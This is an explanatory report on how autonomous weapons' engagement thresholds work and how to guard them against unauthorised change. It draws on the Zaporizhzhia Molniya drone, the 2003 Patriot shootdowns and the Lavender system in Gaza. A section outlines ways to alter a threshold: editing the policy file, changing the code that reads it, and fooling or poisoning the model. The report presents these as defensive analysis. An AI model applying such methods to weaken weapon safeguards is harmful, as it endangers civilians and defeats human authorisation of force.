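# Protecting the engagement thresholds of autonomous weapons from unauthorised changes

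## How an engagement threshold works and how it can be changed

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Newer autonomous weapons recognise targets with a machine-learning model, a program that has learned its rules from large numbers of example images instead of following rules a person wrote. For each object in view, the model produces a confidence score between 0 and 1 for how well the object matches a permitted target. The engagement threshold is the lowest score at which the weapon may attack, if its other conditions are also met. Engagement means the use of force against one selected target, and a false engagement is an attack on something that is not a permitted target.

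The threshold may be only a few characters in the weapon's settings, and changing it does not alter the model. Lowering it makes the weapon attack on weaker evidence, while raising it far enough makes the weapon hold fire against the targets it was bought to stop. An unauthorised alteration is a change to the threshold, or to whatever enforces it, without the approval that the rules require. Nobody has publicly confirmed such an alteration in an autonomous weapon in service, so any assessment of the danger has to rely on related cases: military systems whose criteria led to bad attacks without tampering, sabotage of industrial safety equipment, security tests of other weapons, and laboratory experiments.

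### From sensor to attack

Suppose an army sends out a drone with a camera to find and attack military trucks. A model picks out the objects in the camera's image and scores them, giving one vehicle 0.97 as a military truck and another 0.71. A different part of the program, usually a very short one, reads the threshold from memory and compares each score with it. If the threshold is 0.95, only the first vehicle passes.

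If the score passes the threshold, the program also checks whether the vehicle is inside the permitted area, whether the permitted time has run out, and whether military trucks are on the list of target types for this mission. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants states to impose roughly these kinds of limits by law. Its position paper, ICRC (2022), lists limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, for instance only where no civilians are present. In software, such limits are settings stored with the threshold in a policy file, which is separate from the program and specifies what the weapon may attack, where, when and above which score. If every check passes, the weapon attacks. Otherwise, it should go into a safe state, such as holding fire or asking an operator.

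The threshold matters more in an autonomous weapon than in one with an operator at the trigger. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) tabulates every combination of what an object really is, what the operator perceives and what the machine perceives. Of the four combinations for a protected object, only the one in which operator and machine are both mistaken ends in harm. Without an operator, a mistake by the machine is enough to cause harm.

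People still make decisions about such a weapon, but they make them earlier and in general terms. According to ICRC (2026), sensor inputs and a generalised target profile trigger the strike, so the user cannot determine beforehand exactly who or what it will hit. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes formalising this earlier decision. Her model is the document in which patients state which treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. A commander would likewise work out, without time pressure and with expert help, what the weapon may do, and would be responsible for it under that explicit contract. If we accept her proposal, the threshold is one of the contract's terms, and anyone who changes it between approval and launch makes the commander responsible for a weapon that nobody authorised.

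### The drone recovered in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small fixed-wing Russian drone called a Molniya exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Citing Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage, Kramer (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once close, it selected its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

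Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the newspaper's investigation, including its evidence that the drones were autonomous. They carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside, a commercial product that costs a few hundred dollars. All of this is consistent with autonomous targeting, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone can also fly a pre-programmed route without an antenna, so a missing antenna alone proves little. The stronger evidence came from the minicomputer's unencrypted memory, where Ukrainian specialists say they found terrain images for navigation and code that showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

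That reading comes from one side of the war. Outlook India (2026) notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed any autonomous targeting. The *Times* reporters saw and photographed the modules in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Findings from one Molniya also may not apply to others, because Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* describes a recovered one with a different make of computer board, a FlyCore FC-202.

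Some of the disagreement is about words. People picked the petrol station and the drone picked the tank, so whether the drone "selected a target" depends on which of the two is called the target. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert whom Kramer interviewed, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, calls the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. But according to her analysis, as reported in Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, Russian technology of this kind is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots that shares its main title with Devitt's chapter, finds no universally accepted benchmark for calling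 a weapon fully autonomous and treats autonomy as a spectrum. The Zaporizhzhia drone probably meets the definition at the head of this section, provided the Ukrainian specialists read the code correctly.

None of these accounts mentions a threshold. Recognition software of this type nearly always uses a cut-off score, so the drone very likely had one, but nobody has reported its value, who chose it, or any sign that someone altered it. The three people died because the drone could not get round a building, not because of a low score. The presumed target was also a civilian object. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming at pumps and propane tanks in these trials. Even a perfectly set and guarded threshold does not protect people at a petrol station if its pumps and tanks are on the list of targets.

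Reports from the war describe other such weapons besides the Molniya. Tom's Hardware describes months of Russian self-targeting trials with another drone, the V2U, which has been in combat since February 2025 and carries the same Nvidia module. A Ukrainian drone manufacturer has said that ten quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers in a one-off autonomous test near Bakhmut. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which relays his account, places the test two years earlier and adds that Ukraine's rules currently prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, spoke of newer tests against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. An adviser to the Ukrainian defence ministry said both countries were in the first stages of combat testing, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul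 asupra Ucrainei*.

Ukraine's new interceptor drones, by contrast, fall outside the definition. They fly much of the interception themselves, but an operator selects the target and gives the command to engage, according to a ministry statement cited by Outlook India.

### Choosing the number

Developers choose a threshold using test data, which are images that people have labelled and the model did not see in training. They run the model on these images and count, for each candidate threshold, how many real targets score below it and how many other objects score above it. A higher threshold means fewer false engagements but more missed targets. Because the scores of targets and other objects overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors.

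Estimating the error rate takes a lot of data. To claim with 95% confidence that the weapon would attack fewer than 0.2% of non-targets, testers need to present it with about 1,500 non-targets without a single error. This follows from a statistical rule of thumb that, when no errors occur, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. The non-targets also have to resemble what the weapon will meet in the field, and for a drone sent into an unfamiliar city, that is harder to arrange than the number of trials.

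A score is only useful for setting a threshold if it reflects how often the model is right, a property called calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the objects it scores at 0.9 fit the label. Neural networks are often overconfident after training, so that perhaps 75% of the objects they score at 0.9 fit the label. Developers correct for this by rescaling the scores against labelled data.

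With calibrated scores there is a simple rule for the threshold. Write C_FP for the cost of a false engagement (a "false positive") and C_FN for the cost of a missed target (a "false negative"), and take an object with score p. If the weapon attacks, the chance of a mistake is 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the weapon holds fire, the chance that it lets a real target go is p, so the expected cost is p × C_FN. Attacking is the cheaper course when

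(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

and solving for p gives

threshold = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Someone who judges a false engagement 19 times as bad as a missed target would set the threshold at 19/20, or 0.95. The ratio can also be worked out from the threshold. A threshold of 0.99 implies a ratio of 99 to 1, one of 0.60 implies only 1.5 to 1, and one of 0.50 treats the two errors as equally bad. Anyone who lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.60 is in effect treating a false engagement as 1.5 times as bad as a missed target instead of 19 times, even if they never considered the ratio.

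The reasoning comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical treatment of how to tell a signal from noise. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies the theory to weapons and assigns a value to each of four outcomes: a target classified correctly, noise classified correctly, noise mistaken for a target, and a target mistaken for noise. The best criterion has the highest expected value. The paper's example of an error with a very large negative value is classifying a civilian as a legitimate target. The short rule above is the special case in which correct outcomes have a value of zero and only errors affect the calculation.

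The law of war cannot be reduced to this formula, which trades attacks on civilians against missed targets. If the missed target is important enough, a missile launcher for example, the formula allows the threshold to fall to any level. The law forbids attacks on civilians no matter how many launchers are missed as a result. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must presume that he is.

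Much of the law also concerns things that the score does not measure. Parties to a conflict must take feasible precautions and avoid attacks that they expect to cause excessive harm to civilians nearby. A system may give a propane tank a score of 1.00 even when a family is standing next to it.

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) raises the subtler objection that an identification can be correct but unjustified. In its example, a combatant concludes that someone is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating them. The conclusion is true, but only by luck, because the organisation also treats fighters. The paper also describes a drone that normally combines visual recognition with a human operator's input and outside intelligence. If the drone loses communications, the camera alone may not be good enough, and the drone may have to withdraw. A fixed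 threshold on the camera's score does not adjust for that loss.

It is also not obvious who should decide how bad each outcome would be. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, combine ethical measures automatically in military simulations, but they let the commander handle principles that have no workable measure. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that a forum with many stakeholders should deliberate on the tolerable level of risk, though they concede that it is hard to say who the relevant community would be internationally.

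The formula is still modestly useful for checking consistency. An officer who believes that killing a civilian is far worse than missing a truck cannot also defend a threshold of 0.60.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A weapon passes over 1,000 objects, of which 50 are permitted targets. At a threshold of 0.95, it attacks 70% of the targets and 0.2% of the other objects. At 0.60, it attacks 92% of the targets and 5% of the other objects. The last two rows of the table show the same calculation for a place with only 5 targets per 1,000 objects.

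| Threshold | Targets per 1,000 objects | Targets attacked | Non-targets attacked | Share of attacks on real targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 35 | 1.9 | 95% |
| 0.60 | 50 | 46 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 64% |
| 0.60 | 5 | 4.6 | 49.8 | 8% |

The first two rows show the same model with different thresholds. At the lower threshold, the weapon engages 11 more targets but also makes about 46 more false engagements, so roughly half of its attacks hit something they should not. An accuracy test that compares the model's scores with labelled images would give the same result before and after the change, because the threshold is not part of the model. Only a test of the whole weapon, with the settings it has actually loaded, would show the difference.

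The lower setting adds about 57 objects, all with scores between 0.60 and 0.95. In a well-calibrated model, at least 60% of them would be targets, but here only 19% are. The invented model is therefore about right at the top of its scale and badly overconfident in the middle. Testers who looked only at scores above the approved threshold would have missed this, since the weapon did not act on lower scores. Changing the threshold can make the weapon act on a range of scores that nobody has examined.

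If one false engagement is as bad as 19 missed targets, the 0.95 setting does harm equivalent to about 51 missed targets: 1.9 × 19 for the false engagements plus 15 for the targets it misses. The equivalent figure is about 907 for the 0.60 setting and 50 for a weapon that never fires. Even the approved setting is therefore slightly worse than never firing, because it attacks about 18 targets for each non-target and would need to attack 19 to break even. These numbers are invented, so the result doesn't show that real weapons are worse than not firing, but it does show how little room there may be to lower an approved threshold.

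Raising the threshold does a different kind of damage. If the model never gives a score above 0.998, a weapon with a threshold of 0.999 will still start, fly and pass an accuracy test of its model, but it will attack nothing. A drone that hunts trucks would waste a mission, while the failure of a weapon that defends a town against incoming missiles could kill people there. The threshold therefore needs an upper limit as well as a lower one.

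The third row is perhaps the most awkward case for protecting the threshold, because nobody has changed the weapon. It has only moved to a place where targets are ten times rarer, and its 0.95 threshold now yields about 3.5 correct attacks and 2 false ones. The share of targets among the objects present is called the base rate, and a score is calibrated only for the base rate in the data behind it. If targets and non-targets look the same as before and only the mix has changed, then by Bayes' rule the weapon would need a threshold of 0.995 in the new place to restore the 19-to-1 standard.

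A weapon may well be moved to an area, or used against a type of target, for which nobody tested its threshold. Sari (2026) describes machine learning as allowing autonomous targeting to spread from environments where civilians are mostly absent to a wider range of targets and surroundings. Checking that the stored threshold still equals the approved one would not detect this change, so the approval has to cover the threshold together with the area and target type for which it was tested.

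### Who could change it, and what they could change

Several groups of people have access to a weapon's settings through their normal work. An operator preparing a mission may see the threshold among many other settings, and may have a reason to lower it if the weapon ignored an obvious target the day before. A commander can order a lower threshold, whether or not he has the authority to do so. A maintainer, who loads software and replaces parts, can leave a test configuration in place by mistake. The supplier writes the program, sets its default values and ships updates, so a new threshold may arrive in an otherwise legitimate update.

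An outsider might gain access to a weapon through a network, maintenance equipment or the supplier. Someone who captures a weapon can work on its hardware directly and without time pressure. In Zaporizhzhia, some of the Russian drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. Their memory was not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read what the drones would attack. Nobody has reported whether the specialists could also have rewritten the memory so that the drones accepted the change. Encryption guards against reading the memory, but other protections are needed against rewriting it.

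Only some of these people would mean harm, and an investigator may have trouble telling them apart afterwards. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a similar problem with weapons that keep learning after deployment. If one misidentifies a civilian vehicle, responsibility may get lost between the commander who authorised it, the operator who activated it, the developer, the engineers who trained the model and the authority that certified it. Responsibility can get lost in the same way with a weapon that doesn't learn if there is no record of who changed a setting. Criteria can also be bad without any tampering. In 2003, friendly aircraft met the American Patriot air defence system's criteria for attack.

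Someone who wants a weapon to attack the wrong targets, or none, can use methods that leave quite different traces.

The simplest way to change an engagement threshold is to edit its number in the policy file. The file then differs from the approved version, and comparing the two will show the change.

Another way to change the threshold is to alter the program that reads it. The policy file still contains 0.95, but the program ignores that number, compares the score with a different value, or scales the scores up before the comparison. Checking the policy file will not reveal this, so the check must also cover the program, including the part that rescales the scores for calibration. The definition of unauthorised alteration above includes this case.

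The remaining way is to deceive the model that produces the score by changing what the camera sees, which leaves the file and program as approved. In Zaporizhzhia, Tom's Hardware reports, defenders have propped up plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If this works, the tanks score low instead of high and the drone passes them by. An enemy can also make a harmless object resemble a target. A higher threshold makes the weapon easier to hide from but harder to lure. Blanchard and colleagues list adversarial attacks, which are inputs made to fool a model, among the hazards of autonomous weapons, along with data poisoning, which is the planting of misleading examples in the training data. Poisoning corrupts the model before anyone approves it. Protecting the settings doesn't help against either, so developers have to address both in how they train and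 test the model.

### The basic security terms

A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from a file. Changing a threshold in the file from 0.95 to 0.60 produces a completely different hash. An integrity check tests whether stored data still match the approved version, usually by recalculating the hash and comparing it with the one on record. This reliably catches accidental changes but may not catch an intruder, since someone who can rewrite the file can perhaps rewrite the recorded hash too. To detect such tampering, the authority that approves the file creates a digital signature by combining the file's hash with a secret key that only the authority holds. The weapon checks the signature with a matching public key, which shows who approved the file and that it has not changed since. The public key can verify signatures but cannot produce them, so a captor who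 extracts it still cannot sign a new threshold. In attestation, protected hardware records which software and settings the weapon has loaded and signs the record, so that someone elsewhere can compare it with the approved versions.

A signature is worthless if the targeting software can rewrite the part that checks it or replace the public key. Engineers guard against this through separation, which means keeping the part that enforces a rule out of reach of the other parts of the system. A signature also shows only who approved a threshold, not whether it was sensible, and a tired or dishonest official can sign 0.60 as easily as 0.95. A permitted range addresses this by setting fixed limits outside which the weapon rejects any threshold, whoever signed it. With limits of 0.90 and 0.99, for example, the weapon would refuse both 0.60 and the 0.999 that switches it off. It would also refuse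 the 0.995 needed for the sparse area in the invented example, so whoever sets the range has to know where the weapon will be used. Engineers can combine these protections in a single design that keeps signed settings separate from the targeting software.

Attestation has a practical limit in the weapons now under test. A drone without an antenna cannot send a signed record in flight, so its crew has to obtain and check the record before launch. After launch, only the onboard checks remain.

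## Patriot in 2003: friendly aircraft that met the criteria for attack

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Nobody had tampered with the batteries, whose computers applied criteria that the US Army had approved. At least in the Tornado's case, those criteria were broad enough to include an aircraft returning to land.

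Patriot entered service in 1984. Its criteria for attack were rules about how an object flies, and they involved no neural network or confidence score. Broad criteria still have much the same effect as a low threshold.

### How Patriot classified and engaged

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and a battalion headquarters coordinates multiple batteries. The radar follows each object in the air, and the computer classifies the resulting track, for example as an aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (a missile that homes in on radar transmissions). According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, the computer analysed speed, range, altitude, angle of descent and whether the object was flying as one of a pair.

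The computer also used "identification friend or foe", or IFF. A battery sends a radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers with a code. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder can't answer, so the lack of an answer is only weak evidence of an enemy. Patriot's criteria for a hostile missile nevertheless included the lack of an answer, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings.

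Once Patriot has classified a track as hostile, an operator must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. This account comes from Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), which draws on his more than 35 years of work with air defence systems as an Army psychologist. Because of the automatic mode, *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts Patriot among the systems that have long been able to select and engage targets without a human pulling the trigger for each shot.

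Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the air is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely, so the Army initially advised against using this mode. But intercepting ballistic missiles is too fast and complicated for operators to control each step, and after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to rely on automatic operation.

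### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit it at 2.48 a.m. local time, when it had just begun its descent from about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names the two dead as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator.

The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They queried the track by IFF, got no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

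The criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many models available worldwide, and the board called them "very broad". The Tornado's flight profile met these criteria as it began to descend. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Leaving out missiles that Iraq was not known to have would probably have reduced the crew's protection only slightly.

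The breadth of the criteria was also easy to overlook because the danger arose when a transponder failed. The board found that an answer in Mode 4, IFF's encrypted mode, would have prevented the classification, so an aircraft with a working transponder could presumably fly the same descent safely.

ZG710's transponder had passed a ground check of Mode 4 before the flight, and the navigator checked the switches at the appropriate times, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder responded to any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure, because some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although loading them would not have helped if a power failure had disabled the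 transponder in every mode.

The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board described the battery as operating "autonomously" because it was isolated in this way, but the crew still made the decision to fire. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft without working IFF. The Cove notes that the other Tornado's IFF was working, so knowing that the two were flying together would have been a useful clue.

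The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats and included little on Iraqi weapons or false alarms.

Procedures had also failed to keep the Tornado out of danger. It kept to the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft, but the people who wrote them had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. There was a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but it could not help a crew who didn't know about the failure. The board also criticised the self-defence rules as not robust enough to prevent a Patriot crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft.

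US Central Command, the American headquarters responsible for the region, gave a simpler explanation. It said that the transponder failure had caused the misidentification, and it found no negligence by the crew (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British explanation is more complete, because the failure explains why the Tornado did not identify itself but not why Patriot classified a descending aircraft as a missile, which depended on the system's criteria. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

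### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders apparently wanted another check before any launch. Hawley writes that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready status.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back from a bombing mission over Baghdad. An E-3 early-warning aircraft was tracking both jets and reporting them as friendly, according to CNA (2018), a US organisation that analyses military operations. Patriot was also tracking them, but it classified them as unknown and did not link its tracks to the E-3's. Patriot then reported a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending.

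Two batteries and the battalion's command centre all accepted that there was a missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), citing a Central Command summary, reports that their matching observations made them "increasingly confident". The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. Patriot fired as soon as a launcher was ready, killing White before anyone had taken the second look. The Post instead reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

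If Hawley is right, the standby arrangement had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. The arrangement's effect depended on another setting, the mode, which the tactical director did not have in mind. Both settings were as the commanders had left them.

The reason Patriot reported a missile is less clear. Central Command did not explain it in its summary. CNA says that the system misclassified White's F/A-18, which met the pre-set criteria for a ballistic missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference produced a track where there was no object, and that the interceptor, which uses its own seeker to look for its target as it gets close, found the F/A-18 instead. If Hawley is right, tighter criteria might not have saved White, because they would have been applied to false data.

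The people at the command centre had more information available than the crew that fired on the Tornado. CNA finds that the operator gave the order without examining the track and had not been monitoring the available information, some of which identified the jet as friendly. It also points to earlier decisions, such as the planners' failure to set up protected corridors for returning aircraft. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

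### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance throughout the war and published a summary of its classified report. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, and the board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same period.

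These figures are an example of the base-rate problem. Losing two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 0.005%, which would look excellent in a test. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts only eleven engagements by US units, so those two aircraft made up 18% of the total. With only nine real missiles to engage, Patriot could have shot down no more than about one friendly aircraft per 87,000 sorties if that share were to be 5%. Sorties are a rough measure, because some aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

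The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. It also found faults outside Patriot. Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it properly. The communication links and software needed to combine tracks from Patriot, early-warning aircraft and warships were "simply not there".

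Hawley found that a series of operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem in software upgrades, and operator training did not cover it. Crews still believed that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army's board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews trained "to such a limited standard".

### What changed afterwards

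The most immediate change came after the second shootdown, when the US Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. Like a threshold set too high, the order made friendly aircraft safer but gave the troops below less protection. No more ballistic missiles came, and Patriot did not fire again in that campaign. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

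The British commander who reviewed the RAF inquiry asked for an IFF check after every take-off, in which the aircraft must answer a query, and for a cockpit warning that works in all types of IFF failure. Most of the Ministry of Defence's eight published recommendations deal with IFF, airspace coordination or sharing the findings. None directly proposes tighter criteria for attack, which the US Army controlled, although one asks British liaison officers to follow up on American action.

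The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors, a repair of Mode 4 and more control for Patriot's operators. The Army developed a software release, Post-Deployment Build 6, to address many of the problems from the war. It also added similar incidents to its training and began teaching crews how to question Patriot's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that the training was not much longer than before, and that such incidents still occurred in operational tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

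### Whether an integrity check would have helped

The battery that shot down the Tornado would almost certainly have passed an integrity check, since neither inquiry suggested that its stored criteria differed from the approved version. A digital signature on the criteria would have been valid, and attestation would have confirmed that the battery had loaded the approved software and settings. The mistake was in the approved version, which an integrity check would have protected from change. A crew who knew that the battery had passed the check might even have trusted the symbol on their screen more.

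Limits on how broad the criteria could be, the equivalent of a permitted range, would have helped only if whoever set those limits had considered which missiles Iraq had. If they had started from the same worldwide list, the limits would have allowed the same criteria.

A check that the battery had loaded everything it needed could have caught the missing Mode 1 codes, but it could not have supplied them. The RAF board thought the battery may have had difficulty getting the codes because it lacked voice and data connections to headquarters.

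Finding the fault in the criteria required comparing them with how friendly aircraft flew. The speeds and heights for returning to Ali Al Salem were already written down. Checking a descent at those speeds and heights against Patriot's criteria, assuming the transponder had failed, could have revealed the overlap before any aircraft was at risk.

If Patriot's criteria had been sound and an intruder had widened them to the ones it actually used, the crew would have seen the same symbol and had the same minute to decide. An integrity check before the battery went into action could have detected that change by comparing the altered criteria with the sound, approved version.

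## Lavender in Gaza: a threshold moved by the people in charge

Patriot's criteria were already too broad when the US Army approved them. In Gaza, according to Israeli intelligence officers, the people running the Lavender targeting system sometimes lowered its threshold during the war because they were short of targets. The officers spoke to the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, which published a joint investigation on 3 April 2024. The Israeli military denies much of what they said.

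Lavender recommended people as targets, officers authorised the strikes, and the air force carried them out, so it was not an autonomous weapon. Fortune (2024) contrasted it with the "Terminator-style" weapons that dominate coverage of AI in war. But the people in charge of an autonomous weapon can face the same pressure to change its score threshold, and no officer looks at each target afterwards.

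### What the officers described

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) relies mainly on six unnamed officers who served in the war and had first-hand experience of AI targeting. They said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and a high enough rating made someone a potential target. At its peak, Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants.

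The required rating varied. A senior officer whom the article calls B. said the number of people marked kept changing because "it depends on where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". On days when too few people had a high enough rating, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He described constant, shouted demands for more targets.

B. apparently meant the definition of a target as well as the number. He said that when the army defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, Lavender started marking police officers and civil defence workers. Someone who had worked with the data science team said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Training on their data makes the model give higher ratings to people who communicate as civilians do, even if nobody changes the threshold.

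About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of them. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. B. spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, only to make sure the target was a man. That check could not catch the most common mistake he described, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

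If Lavender was wrong about 10% of 37,000 people, it was wrong about 3,700. The real number may have been higher, because the sample reflected the threshold in use when staff drew it, and mistakes were probably more common among people added at a lower threshold. The article describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", which governed Gaza and had an armed wing. If the checkers counted people who worked for the Hamas government as affiliated, they would have counted a police officer as a correct result.

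### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the *Guardian*, which had received the officers' accounts from +972, that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It said Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources about the military operatives of armed groups, and was not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It also rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

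In a longer description, last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) maintains this position and sets out the procedure. A trained analyst must identify each target under the definitions in international law, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander, who is not one of the officers who identified the target, then decides whether to strike after considering operational, legal and humanitarian questions. The commander must assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for that particular strike, not for a category of strikes.

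According to the same description, Lavender helps analysts connect information about known operatives, staff regularly update the database and verify its data, and a person's inclusion can't be the sole basis for treating him as a target. The IDF says such tools make analysis more precise and reduce errors, and calls reports that they select targets autonomously "completely false". In a statement to the *Washington Post*, carried by the NZ Herald, it added that the tools had, if anything, minimised collateral damage.

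The accounts may differ partly because the IDF describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. A procedure can require an independent examination that in practice lasts 20 seconds. But the IDF and the officers cannot both be right about whether Lavender rated people.

The best evidence that the military had a rating tool comes from a 2023 lecture rather than from the unnamed officers. In footage obtained by +972 Magazine, the head of an Israeli military data science centre described a tool that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people made the final decisions. However, he was describing a tool first used in 2021, and the magazine's article does not quote him naming Lavender.

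The evidence about what happened to the threshold during the war is weaker. It comes mainly from B., and readers cannot judge how much he saw. The officers also differ about dates. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, but others said the army approved automatic use of the lists about two weeks in. The IDF's description gives no error rate or time per check, so outsiders cannot test its account either.

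### Whether the change was unauthorised

Whether lowering the threshold was unauthorised depends on the army's own rules, and B. did not say who lowered it or whose approval that person needed. The change was unauthorised if the army had reserved the decision for a senior officer and B.'s unit made it alone. If the unit was free to choose its own threshold, the change was authorised, however careless it was. If the army had no rule about who could change the threshold, the change was not unauthorised either, because it didn't require anyone's approval. An army could therefore avoid unauthorised changes by not writing down who may make them.

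Another officer's account suggests that the rules gave officers a lot of discretion. The army used tracking software called Where's Daddy? to learn when marked people entered their homes. When the number of attacks fell, this officer added about 1,200 people to the system "totally of my own accord". He said that relatively low-ranking officers could make such decisions, although in retrospect his seemed serious. He apparently didn't exceed his access.

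The IDF says a database entry is never enough to make someone a target. If so, a lower threshold could not make anyone a target by itself, but it could still affect which people analysts spend their time on. The IDF explains who approves targets and strikes, but not who decides which people the database includes.

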